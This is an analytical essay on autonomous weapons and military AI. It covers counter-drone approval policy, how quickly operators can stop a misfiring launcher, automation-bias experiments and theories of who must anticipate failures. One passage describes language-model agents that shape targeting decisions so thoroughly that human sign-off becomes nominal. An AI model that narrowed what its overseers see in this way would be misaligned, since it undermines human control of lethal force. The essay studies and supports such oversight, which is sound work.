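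It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, but an official has to estimate that risk for each base. If enemy drones kill one soldier a week at a base and a new defence would prevent half of those deaths, eight more weeks of testing would lead to four more deaths on average. If the tests would cut the chance of an accident that kills ten people from 5% to 1%, they would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, so the base should get the defence now. At a base in the United States where drones have so far only taken pictures, the same delay would probably do very little harm, while debris and stray shots from the defence could fall on an American town.

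The memo makes it easier to do this badly. An official who refuses has to explain why, but the department's release, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions no such requirement for approvals. In a corrected copy of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An official with doubts might reasonably decide that approval is safer for their career. A simple fix would be to ask for the same signed explanation for approvals and refusals, with an estimate of the risks of each.

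Services are also not allowed to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This will prevent a lot of needless duplication. But a defensive system that operated alone at one base may be placed near another automatic system at the next base, and the two could react to each other. Officials should treat the presence of another automatic system nearby as a material change, even if nobody has altered the code in either one.

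The most promising part of the memo is the interim approval, which officials are supposed to grant when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. A service could field a counter-drone gun at a base within days, but only at night, pointed away from the nearby town, and with a person approving each shot. The approval would expire after three months. The gun would protect the base while the service collects data that no test range could provide. Anyone who wanted to remove one of the limits would have to use that data to justify the change.

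## What can commanders and operators do when a system surprises them?

Commanders and operators often know less about an autonomous system than its developers or the officials who approved it, but they may be the only ones watching when it behaves unexpectedly. To stop it, they have to notice the problem, understand it well enough to respond, decide what to do, and get an order through to the machine. Each step takes time and depends on information from other people.

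### Four steps from surprise to response

Suppose an unmanned launcher fires small missiles at military vehicles on a stretch of road, while an operator several kilometres away watches through its camera. A column of civilian lorries arrives, and the launcher fires at the first one. The operator's task looks like this:

| Step | What the operator needs to know | What she should practise |
|---|---|---|
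| Noticing | What the target looked like, from a picture that the recognition program hasn't already labelled | Finding errors that trainers have planted among many correct results |
| Understanding | The launcher's current mode, its known failure modes and its operating envelope | Telling a single error from a fault that will repeat |
| Deciding | Whether she may stop the launcher herself, and what could get past while it is off | Stopping on weak evidence, including in exercises where the launcher turns out to be right |
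| Acting | Whether the launcher received the order, and whether she can still divert a missile in flight | Sending the order under jamming and using a backup |

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons partly addresses this by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help operators more with understanding and responding to unexpected behaviour than with noticing it, because a status display can show that every component is working while the launcher is firing at lorries.

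The operator doesn't need a full diagnosis, only a judgement of whether the next shot is likely to be wrong too.

An analyst who works with a target list goes through the same steps, but a wrong entry is harder to notice than an explosion on camera. To catch a wrong entry, the analyst needs the source and date of the information behind it. The commanders who nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's answer didn't have those details. To correct the error, the analyst also needs a way to remove the target from every other list it was copied to.

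*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the common elements in definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons. These are training and clear information, a means to intervene, a well-tested system, and a framework for accountability. The paper adds that a means to intervene is only meaningful if the operator has enough time to use it.

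### How many more shots?

If a system engages a target every *τ* seconds and the operator takes *T* seconds to stop it, it will engage *T*/*τ* more targets, rounded down, after the first mistake. Suppose a launcher fires every 20 seconds. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice the mistake, 25 to understand it, 20 to decide what to do and 15 to send the order, or 90 in total. The launcher will fire four more times, at 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds after the first mistaken shot.

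Better training can reduce this but not eliminate it. If the operator notices in 15 seconds, stops the launcher without trying to understand the fault, and needs only five seconds to decide, her response takes 35 seconds and the launcher still fires once more. To prevent that shot, she would need to respond in under 20 seconds. Sending the order takes 15 seconds, so she would have less than five to notice the problem and decide.

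Changing the launcher helps more. If it fires only every 100 seconds, the original 90-second response is fast enough to prevent any further shots. But its maximum rate falls from 180 shots an hour to 36, which might let an enemy column through. The launcher could instead pause for confirmation after every second shot, so that it can fire at most one more missile after a mistake.

These figures assume that the operator recognises the first wrong shot. If smoke or a poor picture means she recognises each wrong shot only half the time, she will overlook one on average before she starts to respond, so the expected number of further shots rises from four to five.

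### When the radio link fails

Now suppose the enemy jams the link for ten minutes, starting just as the launcher fires at the first lorry. The operator sees nothing until the link returns, so her 90 seconds start only then. The order arrives 690 seconds after the first shot, and by then the launcher has fired 34 more missiles, if it carries that many and the lorries keep coming.

A quicker operator would make little difference. If the jamming began 30 seconds after the first shot, when she had already noticed the mistake, she could use the outage to work out what was wrong and decide to stop the launcher. Her order would arrive after 645 seconds and prevent only two of the 34 shots.

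A rule built into the launcher would do far more. If the launcher holds fire after 30 seconds without contact with its operator, it fires only one more missile. But an enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming its communications. A commander may accept this for a launcher that guards a road, but not for a ship's gun that has to stop incoming missiles. The commander has to make this choice before the system goes into action.

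Hepworth and colleagues conclude from problems like this that armies should think about command rather than control. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous system roughly the same way. The launcher's orders might allow it to fire only at tracked vehicles, on one kilometre of road, until four in the morning, and no more than six times.

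This suits a battlefield with unreliable radio, but a machine can't be relied on to interpret orders as a lieutenant would. A lieutenant ordered to close a road to the enemy would know that families fleeing in lorries are not the enemy. The paper compares the principles of mission command and rules out mutual trust for machines, while finding that commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. The commander therefore has to set limits that cover what a human subordinate would understand without being told. A limit of six shots is valuable because it restricts the system's fire even if the commander forgot to mention lorries.

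### One target every 86 seconds

Decision-support software creates a different time problem, because people have to review its proposals before anyone fires. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

An average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have studied a fixed target such as a naval base months before the war. The average doesn't show the worst cases either, since one team might have spent three hours on a bunker and another ten seconds on a warehouse. Airwars reports that Israel announced it hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon on the first day of its campaign there in September 2024.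 That is one every 54 seconds, but it doesn't follow that Israeli officers were less careful.

Staff time per target is more informative. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If each cell handled 1,000 targets a day with half its staff on duty at any time, the old cell would have had 24 hours of staff time per target and the new one about 14 minutes.

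However, the old cell spent little of its time on judgement. Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon project that produced Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and only 3% analysing it. Three per cent of 24 hours is 43 minutes, so on these rough assumptions the time for analysis would fall from 43 minutes to 14, even if the new staff did nothing else. The real campaign surely involved far more than 20 people, but the calculation shows why a deployer should record how long reviewers spend on each target, whether they open the underlying evidence and how many proposals they reject. If they reject none out of 1,000, the deployer could plant errors to find out whether the proposals are excellent or nobody is reading them.

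More time doesn't help if the software has already removed the information an officer needs. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the other options never reach the commander. The article blames institutions that reward speed, not the software. One partial remedy would be to show reviewers a random sample of what the software left out.

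### Do people trust machines too much?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

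*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The researchers tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

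People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure reliance rather than error, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more before they know enough to question it.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers estimated the chance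 of switching at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. This figure is probably too high. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

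The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Trained users may therefore make good use of a one-page summary of a system's test results. The comparison can't prove that military training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians did.

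The experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, which is the more important mistake for an operator watching a launcher. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so operators may be least attentive when a launcher has been right all month.

Experienced military personnel may be more sceptical of machines when lives are at stake. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the software than one based on information from human intelligence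 officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Greater willingness to approve a strike doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because an explanation could persuade an officer to accept a bad recommendation as well as a good one. The participants also knew that they were in a study, and a few careful decisions can't reproduce the strain of making hundreds in one night. Research by the Australian Army Research Centre, which used realistic simulations rather than surveys alone, suggests that users may sometimes give no weight to a support system's data.

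Taken together, the experiments don't support the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they also give deployers little reason to assume the opposite. An armed service should test its own users on its own system, late in a shift, with the system giving some wrong answers and failing to raise some alarms.

### From approving to monitoring

The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees a move from humans starting actions to AI starting them under human monitoring, which could make missing alarms much more important. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, this vision appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting. It is therefore a forecast rather than permission to field such systems now.

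The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine because it describes the present, but it doesn't specify which decisions are "critical". The Pentagon also said that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets, presumably not counting older automatic guns such as the Phalanx as AI.

The change from approving to monitoring matters most when the human is busy. Suppose software proposes 200 strikes in a night, 2% of them wrong, and an officer has time to review only 150. She catches three-quarters of the errors in the strikes she reviews. The 150 contain three errors on average, so 0.75 wrong strikes get past her. If each strike needs her approval, the other 50 don't happen, and the force misses an average of 49 valid targets. If she only monitors, the other 50 go ahead and add one more wrong strike on average, for a total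 of 1.75.

The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Yet the doctrine also predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations, which leaves commanders less time to check anything. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Iran war, has likewise said that humans will always make the final decision while AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds, RTÉ reports. Both can be true, but a final human decision is a much weaker safeguard if nobody has time to question what led to it.

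### Can a trained user be the main safeguard?

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for relying on experienced soldiers to use opaque systems well, because they notice things that no programmer thought to include. A system is opaque when people, sometimes including its developers, can't follow how it gets from input to output. An enemy soldier bathing in a river may be a lawful target, for example, but a human may see a reason not to shoot. Users can also learn how a system tends to behave by working with it.

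Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for later decisions and neither simpler systems nor other people can relieve her. For example, a commander who expects an attack on a second front might let a machine intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on decisions about people.

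This is sensible, but exhausted people are often bad at recognising their own exhaustion. Wood and Rebera rely on officers' good character, and on superiors to withhold opaque systems from officers who lack it. A fixed rule would be easier to enforce. It could, for example, require an officer to hand over after ten hours or 60 target reviews, however alert she feels.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) doubts that even excellent users can do what armies expect of them when AI agents prepare the decision. In her example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. An agent built on a language model can divide this into smaller tasks, send out more sensors, choose which readings to believe, and decide when to ask a human. The agent has made most of the choices that determine the answer before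 an officer sees it.

Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the missing evidence explains the mistake. She doesn't think supervising the agent would solve this, since it makes too many choices for a human to follow in real time. Another AI would have to supervise it, and that AI would also have to interpret the situation. She calls final sign-off in such cases "little more than window-dressing".

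Commanders have always depended on staff who select information for them, so selection alone can't make their judgement worthless. But a commander can question a human analyst about what they left out, whereas an agent's account of its own reasoning may be plausible and wrong. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest when an officer has only seconds to decide, and weaker when the officer has an hour and can call up the original video. Davidovic also acknowledges that it's unclear how far armies already use agents this way. They are clearly interested, since Maven includes a tool for building AI assistants and in June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders.

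Davidovic doesn't think a ban on such agents is realistic. Instead, she recommends testing humans and machines together and building in limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Examples include the launcher's six-shot limit and a list of hospitals that the software can't propose as targets, regardless of an agent's output.

Training seems to help people who can check a machine's answer for themselves, as the cadets could. It can't supply information that the screen doesn't show or restore a radio link that the enemy has jammed. When a system acts faster than its users can respond, their best chance to prevent harm comes before launch, when they choose where and when to use it and what limits to set. Wood and Rebera conclude that people should not deploy a system unless they have a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. Commanders can follow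 that rule only if their armed service lets them refuse a system when nobody can answer their questions about it.

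## On what principle should the duty to anticipate be divided?

A commander can refuse a system if nobody can answer questions about it, but someone must first be responsible for looking for the answers. That job could go to whoever is in command, whoever knows most, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or everyone who handles the system during its life. These four principles give much the same result in easy cases, so a hard case is more useful for comparing them.

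### A snowplough in a mountain pass

Suppose a developer updates the recognition program in a missile launcher so that it can identify an enemy truck with new paint. The engineers notice that the new version is slightly more likely to label a vehicle with a plough as armoured. They tell no one, because they believe the launcher operates in flat farmland. The armed service has approved the launcher for "open country" after testing it on farmland but never in mountains.

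On Thursday a commander sends the launcher to a snowy pass. The program labels a snowplough as an armoured vehicle, and the operator has eight seconds to cancel the shot. She sees a grey shape under a label that has been right all week. The launcher fires and kills the driver.

The engineers knew about ploughs, the service knew it had never tested the system in mountains, and the commander knew there would be snow, but nobody knew all three.

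### Command and knowledge

Under the command principle, whoever has the authority to order a system's use must look for what could go wrong and prepare for it. The commander would have had to find out whether anyone had tested the launcher in snow and, if nobody had, send something else.

The command principle always identifies a responsible person, and armies already train, promote and punish people on that basis. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons within the existing chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that people in high office accept responsibility for such weapons in advance, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, says that armed forces also tend to favour the command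 principle. He compares it to the rule for long-range artillery, under which an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place.

However, an artillery officer has tables that show roughly how far shells scatter, whereas nobody gave the launcher's commander a figure for ploughs. Commanders may have the authority to ask any question, but they still have to think of the right one. The philosopher Peter Asaro, interviewed in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), thinks commanders feel less responsible for a system the harder it is to predict. He would require them to show that they can control a system before they use it in war.

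The knowledge principle requires each party to look for the behaviour its own information lets it recognise, and to warn those who lack that information. It would have required the engineers to follow up what they saw about ploughs, and the service to tell commanders that "open country" meant farmland.

The best argument for this principle is that it is fair. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Common knowledge can serve the same purpose. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible, because everyone knows what a flame does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sparrow similarly argues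 that manufacturers who disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets pass responsibility to those who deploy it anyway.

Matthias and Sparrow discuss who should take the blame after harm, but much of their reasoning also applies beforehand. A strict version of the knowledge principle rewards people for not looking. A developer that never checks how an update affects ploughs has nothing to warn anyone about, and one that does check could bury the warning on page 900 of a manual. The obvious fix is to hold people responsible for what they should have known, but then someone has to decide how much checking is enough, which depends partly on what it costs.

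### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the main purpose of accident law is to minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Posner (2005) explains in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that this means finding the "cheapest cost avoider" and making that party legally responsible.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, turned this into a test. A court has to decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the result. It doesn't have to work out which precautions were worth taking. In the article's example, an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the injurer can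 rely on the victim to take precautions, the accident may never happen, but society spends $45 more than necessary.

The duty to anticipate can follow the same test. Calabresi and Hirschoff would spread the cost of a precaution over all the accidents it prevents. Suppose the launcher's developer could have checked the update on pictures of snowploughs for $2,000, while mountain trials would have cost the service $500,000. The developer's check is cheaper, but it prevents only mistakes about ploughs. The service could order a lock that stops the launcher from firing anywhere the current version hasn't passed a test. If the lock cost $100,000 and prevented 100 accidents of various kinds, it would cost $1,000 per accident, and the service would be the cheapest avoider.

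Calabresi and Hirschoff also acknowledge that the party best at comparing the costs may not be the party best able to act. In that case, a court has to weigh the two advantages. These are often different parties with military systems, as when the developer understands the program but only the service can keep the launcher out of the mountains.

The test's great strength is that it directs effort to where it prevents the most harm. It excludes the operator, because she could not have investigated the update in eight seconds however much money she had. It also discourages different parties from paying for the same precaution.

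But the figures above are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Posner criticised Calabresi for condemning the existing law of negligence without studying how it worked in practice. Anyone naming the cheapest avoider for a new weapon would have even less evidence. The parties also may not know each other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider this a basic flaw in the approach. If the developer doesn't know how hard mountain trials are, and the service doesn't know how easily the developer can test ploughs, neither can tell which of them should act.

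Someone also has to put a monetary value on the driver's life. Posner describes how economists do this for Americans by looking at how much extra pay people demand for slightly more dangerous work. The studies he cites arrive at around $7 million. A snowplough driver in a foreign war never agreed to such a bargain, and if the army puts a very low value on his life, hardly any precaution will look worthwhile.

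### A duty shared across the system's life

Under the last principle, everyone who makes a decision about the system, from its first specification to the report on its latest mission, must anticipate what could go wrong as a result. Jayanti and Avin (2024) make the most detailed case for this in *It Takes a Village*, based on research they first presented in 2020.

Jayanti and Avin wanted to test the British government's position that existing rules and institutions could handle autonomous weapons. They invented an incident in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They adapted the scenario from a war game published by RAND, an American research organisation, and tried it out in a role-play with experts in Cambridge. Then they held a mock parliamentary inquiry. In interviews, 18 experts discussed who should answer for the death and what they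 would need to know to decide. The experts' fields included military strategy, procurement, weapons development, law, ethics and robotics.

The main finding was that "assessing accountability is in the details". The experts kept mentioning decisions that people had made long before the weapon fired, while public debate concentrates on "meaningful human control" over the final attack. Jayanti and Avin group these decisions into eight stages:

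| Stage | Examples of decisions | Main parties |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | What the armed forces need, and which technology to choose | Ministry, its buying agency, contractors |
| Technical design | Whether to build for one task or many, and how to record known limits and failure modes | Contractors, government scientists and analysts |
| Human-computer interaction | Which data to show or leave out, and what to send to the operator, to headquarters and to the logs | Contractors, government scientists and analysts, operators |
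| Testing | What to measure, how often, and how to simulate enemies and surprises | Contractors, buying agency, operators |
| Procurement | How to weigh performance against risk and cost, and how to record this so that others can revisit it | Buying agency, legal reviewers, contractors |
| Deployment | What to tell commanders about the system's limits and track record, and about what is new in this situation | Commanding officers, operators |
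| Engagement | How to keep operators aware of their surroundings and hand over control between them | Operators |
| Feedback | How to report faulty actions so that someone corrects them | Operators, commanding officers, buying agency, contractors |

Jayanti and Avin make three recommendations. First, governments should discuss the whole chain of control, not only the final attack. Second, everyone who works on such a weapon should learn about the law of war, robot ethics and how responsibility is divided, so that more people notice when standards slip under political or financial pressure. They also need ways to report problems. Third, governments should recognise that some design choices are political. An engineer who decides which information an operator sees is partly deciding how the army will kill, so engineers should not make such choices alone.

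The evidence for all this is fairly thin. It comes from 18 experts and one scenario, the findings are preliminary, and Jayanti and Avin don't report how many experts supported each point. Some of the experts also contradicted each other. The list can still be useful without a large survey, because a reader can check whether each decision could affect what a weapon does.

The list also has two gaps that matter in the mountain pass. First, it includes contractors among the main parties in six of the eight stages, but not in deployment or engagement, which is when the launcher killed the driver. Second, it has no stage for updates. A Monday update should send the launcher back to testing, but the stages only run forwards, apart from the feedback at the end. A service that uses the list should add a rule that any update reopens the earlier stages.

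The main objection to sharing the duty so widely is that it doesn't identify who should have acted. In the snowplough case, the engineers, testers, buyers, commander and operator would each have a part, and each could plausibly claim that somebody else's was more important.

### Where the four answers differ

Under the command principle, the duty falls on the commander who chose the pass. The knowledge principle divides it between the engineers and the service, but makes nobody responsible for combining their information. Under Calabresi's test, the duty falls on the developer if the problem is ploughs and on the service if the problem is untested ground. Under the shared principle, everyone has part of the duty.

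The sharpest disagreement is about the commander. People who care most about command would expect her to discover that the service had never tested the launcher in snow, while those who care about knowledge would object that the approval said "open country" and she had no reason to doubt it. Both have a point, because she needed no technical skill to ask where the service had tested the launcher, but she would have needed inside information to ask about ploughs. It seems fair to expect a commander to ask general questions about place, weather and recent changes, but not to guess particular faults.

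None of the four principles gives the operator much of the duty. She could have learned in advance what a wrong label looks like, and she should report the shot afterwards, but she could not have done more in the eight seconds she had. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) supports this with an economic model of who should be liable when an AI system makes things up. In the model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The launcher's operator was already watching, so threatening her with punishment would not have saved the driver.

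### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the search for a responsible person can fail completely. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over the result.
2. A machine that keeps learning acts partly on what it has learned since it left the factory. Nobody can read this from its internal numbers, so its makers can neither predict nor control a particular action.
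3. Operators often can't either, because no manual describes what the machine will do next, and it may act too quickly or on information they don't have.
4. Therefore, nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will improve, but it couldn't have predicted this wait.

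Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control a machine that chooses for itself, and neither could the officer who sent it. He then added three steps:

5. The machine isn't responsible either, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer.
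6. A war is just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this "the least we owe our enemies".
7. Therefore, armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to be held responsible themselves. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find a new way of assigning responsibility for them.

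Both arguments depend heavily on step 2, which doesn't fit every system. The launcher's program changes only when engineers send an update, and they can test each version first. Sparrow himself accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still similar enough to other long-range weapons. The argument is much stronger for a weapon that retrains itself every night without anyone checking the result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

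The gap also concerns who is answerable afterwards. Even if nobody could fairly take the blame for the driver's death, someone could still have had a duty to test the update on snow. If anything, the possibility that nobody will be answerable makes it more important to decide beforehand who should look for such failures.

### Taking responsibility for the unpredictable

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing the particular instance. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might run into the road, but the chance that one might is reason enough to slow down. Similarly, the developer could have predicted that a program adjusted for farmland might do worse in mountains, even though it couldn't have predicted the incident with the snowplough that Thursday.

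Matthias rejects a version of this reply in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right that a percentage doesn't identify anyone to blame for a particular error. But people can prepare without a guarantee. If a service expects two wrongful attacks in 10,000 drone flights, it can keep the drones away from busy roads and decide what to do after the first wrongful attack, without knowing when it will happen.

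The reply becomes weaker as the kind of failure is described more vaguely. It is always foreseeable that something will go wrong, but deciding what to test requires a more specific prediction, such as that recognition may get worse on new terrain after an update.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard offer a different reply, which they call a "moral gambit". People who design or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do something unpredictable. They can go ahead anyway and accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, hoping that nothing bad happens. Taddeo and Blanchard insist that people must accept this responsibility freely and with a good understanding of the technology. They disagree with the bargain that Champagne and Tonkens propose for people in high office, because they think the responsibility can't simply come with the job.

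Taddeo and Blanchard also allow the gambit only for weapons whose purpose isn't to kill or permanently injure people, since users of lethal weapons would be gambling with other people's lives. It might therefore cover an autonomous system that disables enemy radars, but not the launcher in the pass. Even with the radar system, a junior officer may find it hard to refuse the gambit when a general wants the system used. And someone who accepts the blame still has to look for faults. Some people would look harder after accepting it, but others might feel that accepting it was enough.

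The philosopher Deane Baker compares an autonomous weapon to a dog, much as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* does, and points out that owners are accountable even for an unexpected bite. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a British training tool for teams developing military AI, extends the comparison to a dog-sitter. A neighbour leaves a note about the dog's food and favourite toy but doesn't mention that the dog hates postmen. If the dog bites a postman, the sitter is accountable because she was in charge, but the neighbour shares the accountability because the note left out something important.

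This is a good answer to the claim that people can't be responsible for what they don't control, because dog owners accept such responsibility every day. The sitter's story also combines the command and knowledge principles sensibly. But the comparison makes anticipation look easier than it is. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they behave. They have far less experience with autonomous military systems, and a developer's update can change how such a system behaves overnight.

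### Too many hands

The more people share a duty, the easier it is for each to assume that another is doing it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related difficulty in computing as the "problem of many hands". Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to see what any key individual was responsible for.

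Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa explain how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. If either of two parties could prevent an accident, a precaution by one protects both from blame. Each has a reason to leave it to the other, so together they take too little care.

For example, suppose a missed fault would cause a loss of 100, counting both money and damaged careers, and a test certain to find it costs 30. The developer and the service each expect to bear half the loss if neither tests. Each would run the test if it were sure the other wouldn't, because 30 is less than 50, but would skip it if it were sure the other would run it.

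If neither knows, they may each end up testing 40% of the time. Each then faces a 60% chance that the other hasn't tested, so skipping the test costs 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, the same as testing. The chance that nobody tests is 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or 36%. If three parties each expect to bear a third of the loss, the same reasoning gives an 85% chance that nobody tests. With four parties, nobody tests, because each party's share of the loss would be 25, which is less than the test's cost of 30.

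Real engineers and officers talk to each other and often care about more than their own share of the loss, so actual results should be better than the example's figures. The example also assumes that one party's test is enough. Sometimes the service can design a useful trial only if the developer has told it what changed, so the developer's neglect makes the service's testing less useful too.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour rules that set out each party's precautions in advance, with fines for anyone who skips them, whether or not an accident follows. They admit they are describing an ideal regulator, which real ones may not resemble. An armed service could do something similar by withholding payment for any update that arrives without the agreed test results. The developer would then have a reason to test even if it expected somebody else to take the blame for an accident.

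### Blame that lands on the operator

After an accident, blame can fall mostly on one person who had very little control. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But here the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The official report described several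 causes, including training and the feedback the pilots got from the system, while American news coverage focused on the pilots.

A more recent case resembles the launcher more closely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

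Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and the safety driver should have been watching the road. She studied only a few famous accidents, chiefly through American news coverage, so she can't measure how often blame is misplaced. Nor is blame always misplaced. The press blamed the Therac-25 overdoses on the computer rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became public.

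People who expect an operator to take the blame have less reason to look for faults. The launcher's developer might test less carefully if it knew that an inquiry would examine only the operator who had eight seconds. An armed service can reduce this danger by starting every inquiry with the most recent changes to the system and its surroundings, before examining what the operator did.

### One owner for each hazard

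Principles into Practice asks project teams how they ensure that every aspect of a system has "a clearly defined risk and accountability owner". This suggests a remedy for both dangers, in which each known hazard has one named owner, much like a British duty holder, and everyone else must tell that person anything that might affect the hazard.

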